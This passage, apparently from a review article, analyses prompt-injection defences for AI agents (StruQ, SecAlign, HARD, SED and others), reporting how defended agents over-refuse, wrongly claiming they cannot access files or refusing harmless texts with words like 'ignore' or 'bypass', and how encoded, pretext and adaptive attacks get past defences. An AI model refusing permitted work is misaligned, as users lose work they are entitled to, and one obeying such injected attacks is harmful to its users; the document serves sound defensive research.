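| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

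Li and Zhao call failures at the first step "agent incompetence bias", one of three biases they name. In one case, the user asked for a quarterly report in the documents folder, and the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. Most of StruQ's failures were invalid actions, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

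Their second term, cascade amplification bias, describes how one failure can stop an agent from completing the rest of a task. The SecAlign version of Mistral checked a bank balance correctly, then gave the same refusal nine times when it should have made a transfer. In their summary, Li and Zhao compare timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for baselines, but these figures come from different models. Compared with the undefended version of each model, SecAlign still increased timeouts severely, from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama.

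The timeouts probably understate the damage in some rows. Li and Zhao define a completed task as one that ends with a correct result, but in every row their completion rate is exactly 100% minus the timeout rate, so no run is counted as finishing with a wrong answer. StruQ's Llama took a valid first action on only 22 tasks but finished 40 within two steps, so in at least 18 of those it had at most one step left to do the work and report it. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B completed only 39 of the same 97 tasks in tests by He and colleagues, while Li and Zhao report that the Meta SecAlign version of that model completed 83. The setups differ, but the gap is another reason to treat the completion rates as the share of runs that ended in time.

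The third, trigger bias, is a tendency to judge text by whether it contains suspicious words. Li and Zhao tested it with 350 separate prompts, of which 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half of the harmless texts concerned security.

| Agent | Refused, general technical texts | Refused, security texts |
|---|---|---|
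| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

These results are the best evidence for Li and Zhao's explanation, shortcut learning, in which the models learned surface features that happened to mark attacks in the training data. StruQ's Llama refused both kinds of text equally often. SecAlign seems to have learned a more selective shortcut, reacting to a trigger word mainly when the subject is security.

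Li and Zhao also point to attacks that lack familiar attack language. Encoded attacks got past the StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 86% and 81% of the time, compared with 14% for the undefended model. For attacks with an innocent-sounding pretext, the rates were 78% and 73%, compared with 22%. Meta SecAlign let through 53.4% of direct harmful requests but only 2.8% of prompts meant to remove its restrictions, which more often contain such language.

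The selection of prompts weakens this comparison. Li and Zhao chose 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, so the selection itself accounts for much of the decline. They also picked the harmless texts to expose false refusals. They present the set as a stress test, and its percentages do not estimate failure rates in normal use.

Li and Zhao give three more arguments for shortcut learning. The first-step failures happened before any outside text appeared, so hostile content in tool results could not have caused them. Failed tasks clustered at the ten-step limit, which suggests that retries kept meeting the same obstacle. And if certain words nearly always mark attacks in the training data, a model can reduce its training error by reacting to those words alone.

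The early failures show that training damaged the agents, but they are weaker evidence that it made them sensitive to attack words, since a request to find a quarterly report contains none. StruQ may have made Llama and Mistral worse at formatting tool calls in general. Li and Zhao checked for a simple mismatch by removing StruQ's markers before reading each action, and they found by manual inspection that most invalid outputs had other faults. But a model can lose the ability to write a tool call without mistaking the task for an attack. Some retries also succeeded, since at least 56 of the 78 tasks that StruQ's Llama finished began with a failed step.

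Meta SecAlign is an exception. When the harness labelled every tool result as untrusted, as Meta intended, the agent completed 89.7% of tasks and never refused. On 1,000 single prompts without that label, Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of attacks and 0.2% of benign prompts, while its base model refused 79.6% of attacks. Labelling the attack prompts as untrusted raised Meta SecAlign's attack refusals to 79.6%, but benign refusals rose to 3.6%. Li and Zhao object that developers would have to identify attacks before labelling them. This is a problem for text that a user pastes into a request, but a harness can label all tool results without identifying the hostile ones.

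### How much loss to accept

Some loss of useful work may be a fair price for security, so testers need to decide on a limit before they see the results. In symbols, the condition that Le and colleagues set for a defence is:

U(with rule) ≥ (1 − δ) × U(without rule)

U is the share of tasks completed, and δ is the largest relative drop in U the team will accept. With δ = 0.05, an agent that completes 80% of tasks without the rule must complete at least 76% with it.

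The condition should hold separately for ordinary tasks, near-misses and tasks under attack. It can be too easy to meet for tasks under attack. If attacks reduce the unprotected agent's utility to 30%, a rule that leaves it at 28.5% passes, although users get very little done. It is sensible to also require a minimum relative to the same agent's utility without an attack.

A small suite can miss a loss that exceeds the limit. As with clean replay results, a team needs 59 independent tasks without a regression to show with 95% confidence that the loss is below 5%, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051 and 0.95^59 is about 0.048. If one task regresses, the team needs 93 tasks in total for the same confidence. Showing that the loss is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 tasks with no regressions.

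Each set needs its own 59 tasks that the agent can complete. The undefended Llama completed only 39 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which is too few. Even if a rule broke none of those 39, the upper bound on the loss would be about 7.4%.

### From single calls to whole tasks

Developers often measure a pattern rule's false alarms per tool call, which understates how often the rule disrupts users' tasks. If a rule wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls and the errors are independent, it will block at least one call in about 18% of 20-call tasks (1 − 0.99^20). To keep that share below 5%, the rule can block only about 0.26% of legitimate calls.

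The stricter mode of Agent Threat Rules flagged about 0.24% of harmless samples, so it would just meet that limit if it flagged harmless tool calls at the same rate. The default mode flagged about 9%. At that rate, it would interrupt about 85% of 20-call tasks if it blocked every match, which helps explain why the project intends it for advisory use.

In practice, false blocks tend to cluster. A rule may block the same step every time a user asks for a particular report and never affect anyone else, so fewer tasks fail than the calculation predicts, but the same ones fail repeatedly. Some agents also recover from a blocked call by using another method. The per-call figure is useful for rejecting a rule early, but measuring how much work the rule prevents requires running whole tasks.

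Attacks are also rare compared with legitimate calls, and this affects how far anyone can trust a block. Suppose one call in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and a rule detects 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls. A million calls would give these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack calls | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

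Only 90 of the 10,089 blocks are correct, or about 0.9%. If every block asks a person to confirm the action, they will see about 112 requests for each real attack and may soon start approving requests without reading them. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct blocks to only 1%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

A test set with equal numbers of attack and legitimate calls hides the problem, since about 99% of the blocks on it would be correct. To show that the false alarm rate is below 0.009%, testers would need about 33,000 independent legitimate calls with no false blocks. No one is likely to write that many tasks, but a company can run a pattern rule over its records of past tool calls. It can also deploy the rule to log matches without blocking them, then review the matches before enforcing the rule.

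### Comparing the paired results

Li and Zhao used Fisher's exact test, which treats two sets of outcomes as coming from unrelated groups. But their defended and undefended agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired test makes better use of the data. McNemar's test looks only at tasks with different outcomes in the two conditions. Let b be the number completed only without the defence and c the number completed only with it. If the defence made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. For large counts, the test statistic is:

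χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With fewer than about 25 differing outcomes, testers can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

The overall completion rates don't supply b and c. In Li and Zhao's study, the undefended Llama-3-8B finished 84 tasks and its StruQ version finished 78. StruQ might have lost six tasks and gained none, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03, or lost 16 and gained ten, which gives about 0.33. The first result would be fairly good evidence of harm, but the second could easily be chance. A report that lists the result for each task lets readers tell these cases apart.

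A rule can fail the acceptance condition even if McNemar's test gives a p-value above 0.05. The test helps to establish whether a difference is real, while the acceptance condition determines whether it is too large. Suppose an agent completes all 50 tasks in a suite without a rule and 45 with it. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold, but the agent completes 10% fewer tasks, so the rule fails the acceptance condition at δ = 0.05. In a very large suite, even a trivial loss can produce a tiny p-value.

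The test needs one pair of outcomes per task. If testers run each task five times in each condition, they can count a task as completed when at least three runs succeed. Entering all five runs as separate pairs would overstate the evidence, because repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. Alternatively, testers can calculate each task's success rate in both conditions and analyse the differences, which keeps more of the information from the repeated runs.

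### Planting a rule that should fail

A suite may show no regressions only because none of its tasks involves the kind of action the rule restricts. To check for this, testers can run the suite on a rule they know is too broad. In the invoice case, they could use Rule B, which blocks all forwarding outside the company. If Rule B passes, the suite has too few tasks that involve legitimate outside mail, and a pass for any other forwarding rule is weak evidence that the rule leaves such mail unblocked.

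The planted rule should be plausible, because almost any suite would catch one that blocks every tool call. Useful controls include rules that ban one tool, block a common word or reject every instruction in retrieved text. Testers can then narrow these rules to see how small a fault the suite detects. A suite that catches Rule B might miss a rule that blocks outside mail only when it has an attachment. Any automatic check for overly broad new rules needs the same kind of control.

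A dummy rule that should change nothing tests whether the suite reports false regressions. If the suite reports a regression with the dummy in place, random failures or a fault in the test setup could cause false regressions for real rules too. For a pattern rule, the dummy can be an expression that never matches. For a policy rule, it should be a harmless passage about as long as the real rule, because added text can itself affect the agent.

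These controls belong in every run of the suite because the test environment can change between releases. McAfee could have planted a definition that matched svchost.exe and required an alarm from every supported combination of Windows version and product. The missing alarm for Service Pack 3 would then have exposed the gap before the real update went out.

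## HARD: rules evolved from failed runs

HARD, which Ruan and colleagues published in August 2026, applies each new rule as soon as a language model writes it. They tested the evolved defences on held-out attacks and benign tasks, but no rule had to pass either test before the agent began using it. The experiments are still informative because they compare pattern rules, policy rules and both together against the same kinds of attack.

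### From a failed run to a new rule

In each round, the agent first attempts a set of training attacks. A judge model, GLM-5, scores the record of each run, and HARD keeps the runs in which the attack succeeded. Another model, the router, then sends each of these failures to one of two rule writers.

HARD's router sends a failure to the pattern-rule writer if it contains a dangerous tool call that a mechanical check could recognise in advance with few false alarms. It sends a failure to the policy-rule writer if the failure depends on intent, authority or the source of an instruction, or if the evidence is weak. If the router chooses a pattern rule with a confidence below 0.55, HARD sends the failure to the policy-rule writer instead.

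Each writer works through its failures in batches of eight. Batching saves model calls and encourages the writer to look for what several failures have in common. Updates take effect immediately, so the second batch starts from the defence the first one produced.

The policy writer returns a complete new policy each time, and its prompt instructs it to extend an existing rule to cover a new failure where possible. The pattern writer returns only additions, and HARD automatically keeps all the earlier rules. The loop has no step that removes a pattern rule that turns out to be useless or harmful.

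Ruan and colleagues formally define a failure as a run that is either unsafe or not useful enough, but the procedure in their appendix collects only successful attacks. If a new rule stops an attack by making the agent abandon the user's task, HARD discards the run, and neither writer receives any record of the abandoned task. The loop also contains no benign tasks that could reveal the problem.

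### Instructions against memorising

The prompts are meant to prevent overfitting. Both prohibit the writer from memorising task identifiers or exact task wording, and from using the names of attack categories. The policy writer must also avoid exact file names and state each rule as a general security principle.

The pattern writer must never base a rule on the folders where the benchmark places its files, because benign tasks use the same folders. Before finalising a rule, it must check whether the rule would match a benign task. If so, it must narrow the expression to match only commands that contain the dangerous part.

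These instructions are sensible, but only the pattern writer itself checks whether it has followed them. HARD does not run the new expression on any benign tasks, so the pattern writer can only consider ones it makes up. The failure records also contain details that the prompts forbid it to use. In the paper's example, the task identifier describes the type of attack. According to the appendix, the pattern writer does not receive grading information, but its prompt instructs it to start with the grader's account of what went wrong.

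In one of the paper's case studies, a user asked the agent to write a software package that would steal cloud credentials and give itself administrator rights. From the failed run, the pattern writer produced a rule that matched any line containing both a credential name and a word associated with those rights. When the agent received the same request again, it put the two on separate lines, and the attack succeeded. Replaying the request once could therefore have exposed the faulty rule. From the same failed run, the policy writer produced a rule that made the agent refuse.

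In another case, only the pattern rule worked. The user asked the agent to search a computer for programs that run with elevated privileges, and presented this as a security audit. The pattern rule blocked the command. The policy rule made an exception for authorised defenders, and the agent applied it because the user claimed to be doing an audit, although nothing had verified the user's authority. However, the pattern rule would also block an administrator running a real audit. Such an audit would be an obvious near-miss benign task, but Ruan and colleagues do not report testing one.

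### Systems that check a rule first

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an independent check can add. Its system also uses failed runs to write policies and program code for an agent's harness. A separate model, the Criticizer, reads the proposed defence without seeing the tasks, earlier results or the writer's reasoning. It checks each rule for simple evasions, such as renaming a file, rewording an instruction or using an equivalent tool, and sends back any rule that depends on such details.

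The system then tests each defence that passes this review on a small mix of benign tasks and attacks. It drops any defence that breaks the agent or does clearly worse than no defence, and runs the rest on the full set of search tasks. At the end, it returns the defence with the best combination of utility and ASR.

Li, Ma and colleagues repeated three of these searches without the Criticizer. The resulting defences scored at least as well on the search tasks, but their held-out scores (utility minus ASR) were 19.5 points lower on average, and 31 points lower on the file-system tasks. A blind audit found more than twice as many rules tied to literal names from the benchmark in these defences as in those built with the Criticizer. Running more of the search tasks would not have exposed these rules, because the same names appeared throughout those tasks.

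The experiment included only three searches, and it can't show how much the same review would improve HARD, because HARD's prompts already discourage some of these shortcuts. It does show that rules can score well on the tasks used for learning and still be severely overfitted. EvoSafeHarness can also delete rules. After it found a general rule that kept sensitive data within the locations named in the task, it removed several older rules that each blocked one way for the data to leak.

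A defence can pass these checks and be weak. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also runs HARD's agent, direct attacks in the file-system domain still succeeded 74.3% of the time, down from 94.3%.

*HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates new tests alongside each update. One model writes a safety specification, while another writes attack cases and cases that the agent can complete safely. HASTE withholds the new cases from the models that write the specification and revise the harness. It then runs the revised agent on these cases and passes the results to the models that write the cases and the specification for the next round. A revision that blocks useful work therefore counts as a failure, which the next round can repair.

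If HASTE has a few real examples of the attack, it compares the versions from every round on those examples and keeps the one with the best balance of safety and usefulness. Without examples, it keeps the last round's version regardless of how well it did, so it can keep a bad revision.

Xiong and colleagues tested both settings on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky agent tasks, with four models. Average ASR fell from 51.4% to 35.8% without real examples and to 28.5% with them. The share of tasks completed both safely and usefully rose from 44.5% to 49.8% without real examples and to 58.4% with them. The setting with real examples also included the selection step, so these results don't isolate the effect of choosing between rounds.

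### What the held-out half tests

Ruan and colleagues took most of their attacks from a benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*. Three people worked on both projects. The benchmark gives agents working tools inside isolated containers, along with prepared inboxes, files and accounts. HARD's experiments use four of its attack categories:

- In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful.
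- Indirect prompt injection is the familiar kind, planted in content that the agent reads for an honest user.
- In memory contamination, a malicious instruction is already in the agent's stored memory.
- In skill poisoning, a skill that the agent has installed contains hidden harmful functions.

HARD evolves a separate defence for each category. Ruan and colleagues sort each category's tasks by a scrambled version of their identifiers and split the list in half. This gives 82 training and 83 test tasks for direct injection, 77 and 78 for indirect injection, 51 and 52 for memory contamination, and 80 and 81 for skill poisoning.

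The split is at the new-task level of holdout, because the test tasks are new but many use techniques that also appear in the training half. For example, every memory task ties a plausible phrase to a harmful action, and the indirect injections use a small set of templates. The main comparison doesn't test a defence on a category it hasn't learned from. Testing the rules learned from contaminated memory against poisoned skills would do this without new attacks.

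Some training and test tasks may be even more alike. HARD uses 161 skill-poisoning tasks, while the original benchmark has 110. Li, Wang and colleagues also test disguised versions of their skills, which move the harmful action from the skill's description to a script. If the extra 51 tasks are disguised copies, a random split would put one version in the training half and the other in the test half for about half of these pairs.

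The same judge model scored the training and test runs, so we can't tell from the held-out half whether the rules have come to suit that judge's way of scoring. Having another model or people score a sample of test runs would help to find out.

### Two sets of attack figures

The paper gives two different sets of ASRs for the combined defence:

| Attack category | ASR in the main results table | ASR in the text |
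|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Indirect injection | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Memory contamination | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Skill poisoning | 7.4% | 10.2% |

The main text says that each static-attack result is a mean over four repeats, but the appendix says that the reported results come from a single pass. The paper seems to mix the two. Most attack success rates in the results table correspond to a whole number of test tasks, as a single pass would produce. For example, the 16.9% for policy rules on direct injection is 14 of 83. The figures in the text fit totals from four passes, such as 51 of 332 for 15.4%.

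The comparisons below use the results table because only it gives figures for all the variants on every attack. The discrepancy is a reason to give little weight to gaps of a few points, particularly on memory contamination, where one attack success rate is twice the other.

Ruan and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻⁸ for the combined defence against each of four alternatives, in every attack category. They pooled the four repeats to get these values, although runs of the same task are not independent. In the text, they report an ASR of 12.8% on indirect injection for Shield, one of three hand-written defences compared, which is about ten of the 78 tasks. If the combined defence had stopped all ten of those attacks and failed on no other tasks, an exact test that counted each task once would give a p-value of about 0.002. That would still be good evidence of a difference, but far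 weaker than the published value.

### Pattern rules, policy rules and both

The last two rows of this table cover attacks that change or unfold over time.

| Attack | No added defence | Pattern rules only | Policy rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Memory contamination | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
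| Skill poisoning | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Rewritten prompts | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Attacks over several sessions | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

With pattern rules, the agent stopped only one more of the 78 indirect injection attacks than it did undefended. Pattern rules reduced direct injection by about a fifth, while policy rules reduced it by three-quarters. Many direct attacks probably contained nothing distinctive for a pattern to match. Ruan and colleagues had added tasks from AgentHazard, a benchmark whose tasks lead to a harmful result through steps that each look plausible.

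Memory contamination is the exception, with the two kinds of rule performing about equally. The pattern rules let through 16 of 52 attacks and the policy rules 17. Many of these attacks end in a recognisable action, such as disabling a security plug-in or changing a system file. The two kinds of rule also seem to have stopped different attacks, since using both cut ASR to less than half its level with either kind alone.

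The combined defence had a lower ASR than all three hand-written defences in the four static categories. That comparison favours HARD, because it had learned from half of the benchmark's tasks and the hand-written defences had not. Even with this advantage, pattern rules alone did worse than Shield on direct injection, with an ASR of 53.0% against 36.1%.

### When the attack changes

To produce the rewritten prompts, an attacking model keeps the harmful goal but revises the request based on the agent's response and the judge's feedback. For example, it can claim authority, invent an emergency or split the request into parts. The test uses the strongest prompt it finds.

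With both kinds of rule, these attacks still succeeded in 22 of 83 tasks (26.5%), compared with 30 (36.1%) for the undefended agent. If the two sets of runs were independent, a 95% interval for the reduction would be about −4 to 24 percentage points. On the original direct attacks, the same type of defence had cut successes from 55 to 10.

Without a defense, rewriting nearly halved the attacker's success rate, from 66.3% to 36.1%. This is odd, because an attacker who could fall back on the original prompt should do about as well as before. Li, Wang and colleagues found that this method does not reliably strengthen an attack. It increased the rate of unsafe outcomes for seven of their twelve models, lowered it for four and left one unchanged. The 26.5% is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Ruan and colleagues also don't report how many rewrites the attacker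 could try.

The multi-session attacks plant something that looks harmless, then use it in a later session. The paper reports results for these attacks on both a training half and a test half, so the defences had learned from attacks of this kind. Over five rounds, the set of pattern rules grew from none to 97. ASR fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the training half, a drop of 11 tasks out of 82, and from 28.9% to 26.5% on the test half, a drop of two tasks out of 83. Most of the improvement did not carry over to new tasks, despite the instructions against memorising.

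Policy rules alone had a lower ASR than the combined defence (4.8% against 12.1%). Ruan and colleagues suggest that the router takes away failures from which the policy writer could have learned a general principle. In their example, the attacker split a program's name across several innocent-looking steps. None of the combined defence's 18 pattern rules matched the result, and its policy lacked the rules about disguised commands that the policy-only version had learned. The explanation is plausible, but the gap is only six tasks, and one example cannot show that routing caused it.

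The policy rules' ASR was 4.8% on the test half, compared with 11.0% in training. The paper also interprets this drop as a sign of stronger transfer, but good transfer would make the two figures similar. The lower ASR more likely reflects chance or an easier test half, and the undefended agent also did better on that half.

### What the clean benign tasks missed

Ruan and colleagues measured benign utility on 25 tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark of everyday agent work such as scheduling meetings, writing code, sorting email and managing files. The tasks were not chosen to resemble the attacks. Even a run with no regressions on 25 independent tasks could not rule out an 11% loss of utility, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to measure the remaining loss.

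The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the rules. The undefended agent's benign utility ranges from 88.1% to 95.7% across the six attack settings, although neither the agent nor the attack-free tasks should have changed. Its lowest score is in the memory-contamination setting, where all three hand-written defences also have their lowest scores. The combined defence's apparent gain there, from 88.1% to 95.0%, is therefore weak evidence that its rules improved performance on benign tasks.

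Utility under attack shows much larger changes. It doesn't apply to direct attacks, in which the user has no honest task.

| Attack | No added defence | Pattern rules only | Policy rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 24.2% | 24.0% | 6.7% | 17.8% |
| Memory contamination | 57.8% | 60.2% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| Skill poisoning | 49.3% | 56.3% | 90.6% | 95.1% |

For contaminated memory and poisoned skills, the rules both stopped the attacker and helped the user. For indirect injection, policy rules cut ASR from 20.5% to 1.3%, but the agent also lost nearly three-quarters of its utility under attack. Benign utility fell only from 95.5% to 95.0%. An agent that gives up on a task when it finds a planted instruction would produce this pattern, because the clean tasks contain no planted instructions.

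Ruan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the setting, where every defence stayed below 25%. In the original benchmark, twelve other models averaged between 63.7% and 94.3% on the user's task when the planted text appeared alongside the information they needed. Li, Wang and colleagues do not score utility when the attacker has replaced all of that information, because the agent can no longer do the task. HARD's test set may contain many tasks of this second kind, which may explain the low starting point.

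The agent faced the same tasks, so the difficulty of the setting does not explain the fall in utility from 24.2% to 6.7%. Security did not require so large a loss, since the combined defence had the same ASR of 1.3% and kept utility under attack at 17.8%.

The choice of model for writing the rules had an even larger effect. The poor result with GPT-5.5 against memory contamination came from a comparison of four models, each serving as both router and rule writer for the combined defence:

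| Rule writer | Utility under attack | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.9% | 94.7% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 96.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.1% | 96.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.2% | 94.9% | 20.3% |

On the clean tasks, the four defences score within two percentage points of one another, with GPT-5.5's slightly ahead of GLM-5.2's. Under attack, GPT-5.5's rules preserved less than a tenth as much utility as GLM-5.2's and let more attacks through. HARD could not correct the low utility because it never showed the rule writer runs in which the agent stopped the attack but abandoned the user's task.

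## SED and Membrane: rule memories that grow with each attack

HARD's rule writers never saw a run in which the agent stopped an attack but abandoned the user's task. SED, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, also learns nothing from such runs, because it uses only runs that its judge labels harmful. Membrane, published by Choi and colleagues in June 2026, pairs each attack it learns from with a similar request that it should allow. Both teams report large falls in ASR and modest losses of legitimate work. How well those results would apply to new attacks depends on how closely the test attacks resembled those already in memory.

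### How SED arranges its rules

After a harmful run, a language model proposes up to three rules, each covering one kind of failure. For a prompt injection, the rule should make the agent ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's task. SED then places each rule in a tree, with general rules above more specific ones:

1. SED compares the new rule's name with the names of stored rules. If none is similar enough, the rule starts a new branch.
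2. Otherwise, a language model compares the rule with its nearest neighbours. It can merge the rule with a near-duplicate, place it above a narrower rule, start a new branch or add it to a family of related rules.
3. When a rule joins a family, the model rewrites the family's parent rule to cover all the members, unless the parent already covers the newcomer.

SED selects up to three rules whose text is closest in meaning to the user's request, with at most two from the same family. It adds their nearest parents and puts the set in the agent's instructions. A fixed preamble limits each rule to requests that fall within its scope and contain the harmful element it describes, and role-play or urgency alone is not grounds for refusal.

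The parent rules are meant to catch variants that the narrower rules miss, but generalising can make them too broad. In the invoice case, SED might store one rule about forwarding invoices when an email requests it, and another about sharing client lists when a calendar entry does. A sound parent rule would cover any outside transfer requested only by retrieved text. If the model dropped that condition, the parent rule would cover all outside transfers, much like Rule B.

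Retrieval could also fail for prompt injections, because SED searches for rules using the user's request, before the agent has opened the document that contains the attack. If SED learned a rule while the agent was paying a bill, it might not retrieve that rule when the user asks for a summary of a web page, even if the page contains the same planted instruction.

### Results on fixed attacks

Le and colleagues tested SED on eight benchmarks, starting each with an empty memory. The table gives results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. It also includes DRIFT, an existing defence they ran for comparison, and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark for prompt injection.

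| Measure | No defence | SED | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, ASR | 49.0% | 0.42% | 3.69% |
| AgentDojo, benign utility | 89.69% | 89.69% | 86.60% |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 44.36% | 87.88% | 76.08% |
| AgentDyn, ASR | 33.04% | 0.54% | 2.14% |
| AgentDyn, benign utility | 73.33% | 73.33% | 28.33% |
| AgentHarm, average harm score | 42.6% | 6.2% | 31.06% |
| AgentHarm, benign utility | 67.3% | 63.1% | 76.73% |

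The AgentDojo percentages match whole-number counts out of 949 test cases, so SED probably let through four attacks, compared with 465 for the undefended agent. Utility under attack nearly doubled, so SED did not block attacks by making the agent give up on its tasks.

DRIFT's results show why one set of benign tasks isn't enough. In DRIFT, a model reads the user's task and lists allowed and forbidden actions, and another model call checks each tool call before it runs. With DRIFT, the agent completed three fewer of the 97 clean tasks on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, benign utility fell from 73.33% to 28.33%, or from 44 to 17 of 60 tasks.

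Le and colleagues do not analyse this loss, but one AgentDyn task suggests a cause. The user asks the agent to buy a smart watch, and the shop emails a one-time code at checkout, so the agent has to read the user's mail to complete the purchase. A list of allowed actions based on the original request could easily omit that step. DRIFT's developers might also get better results with other settings.

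### Attackers who revise their prompts

Le and colleagues also tested SED against two tools that revise their prompts in response to the defended agent's replies. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies that have worked, while X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to carry on a conversation. The researchers used both to seek harmful answers to requests from HarmBench.

| Agent's model | Attack | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
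|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED's advantage is very large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but some of the gaps on the other two models are small enough to be chance.

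In a separate stream of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10 against SED and 98 against the undefended agent. Its successes against SED included the earliest requests, when the memory was still empty, and took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with 3 against the undefended agent. The ASR for the whole stream therefore averages early requests, when the agent was unprotected, with later ones, when it was better protected, so a longer stream of similar attacks would produce a lower ASR for the same defence.

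All of these adaptive tests used chat requests. The 0.42% on AgentDojo comes from fixed injections, so it is little evidence of how an attacker would fare if they could revise the planted text after watching the agent respond.

### How new the later attacks were

SED learned from the same stream of cases it was scored on. It learned from each run only after that run finished, but many later cases were probably similar to earlier ones. AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attacker goals, so the same tasks and goals recur throughout the benchmark.

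Le and colleagues do not state how many injection templates they used. Their detailed examples from AgentDojo and AgentDyn share one template, a note that claims to come from the user and asks the agent to do something else before the original task. If most of the injections took this form, one good rule against such notes could stop nearly all of them. SED's apparent success after only four failures is consistent with this and shows fast learning, but 949 cases built on the same template would provide much less evidence than 949 different attacks.

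SED did less well on DTap, a platform that tests agents in customer-management, workflow and coding environments. Even with an additional guard that could block unsafe tool calls, indirect injections against the DeepSeek agent still succeeded 19–26% of the time, down from 79–90%. The coding stream had 1,424 runs, but the paper counts 286 coding tasks, so SED may also have been run on many of the tasks more than once.

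An ablation, which adds the parts of a system one at a time, helps separate recall from generalisation. The last column gives the share of attempts in which the agent ran risky code on RedCode, a benchmark for coding agents.

| What SED's memory contained | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | RedCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Records of successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
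| Rules written from those records | 28.1% | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Rules arranged in a tree | 17.8% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

Recalling past attacks accounted for 70% to 83% of the total reduction. One would expect this if the later attacks closely resembled the earlier ones. Writing rules and arranging them in a tree still helped, particularly against AutoDAN-Turbo. However, the ablation does not include AgentDojo or any benign tasks, so it can't show whether the more general parent rules also blocked legitimate work.

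In another test, Le and colleagues stopped SED from learning after 100 requests while X-Teaming continued to attack a GLM-5.2 agent. The cumulative ASR was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning. The frozen rules therefore helped with requests that SED had not learned from, but X-Teaming generated those attacks too.

None of these experiments withholds a whole attack technique. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED may do worse against attacks that differ substantially from those in memory, because it may not retrieve or apply the right rule. A direct test would build the memory with one kind of injection, freeze it, and then try the same attacker goals with a different kind.

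### Who decided what SED would learn

A deployed agent cannot look up which attacks succeeded, so SED has to rely on its judge. Le and colleagues state that the judge does not receive the benchmark's attack labels. However, Noor and Jiang, who later worked with the released code, report that SED's AgentDojo evaluation used the benchmark's ground-truth checker to decide which runs entered the memory.

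Both accounts could be true if the judge diagnosed runs without seeing the labels and the checker then chose which ones to store. It would still be unclear whether the published figures came from this version of the code. If they did, SED had help that it would not have in use, because the checker would have kept harmless runs out of the memory and identified attacks that the judge might have missed.

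Some benign tasks in AgentHarm include a step that looks suspicious on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge mistakenly labelled some of these runs harmful, so SED wrote rules that blocked similar benign tasks. Noor and Jiang also relied on the judge instead of the checker when they induced over-broad rules in SED. Running the original AgentDojo test with both the judge and the checker would show how much the choice affected the results.

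### What SED's rules cost legitimate users

The unchanged benign utility on AgentDojo is weaker evidence than it appears, because gains on some tasks could have offset losses on others. Le and colleagues also do not say when they ran the benign tasks. If they ran them before the attacks, the memory would have contained no rules that could make those tasks fail.

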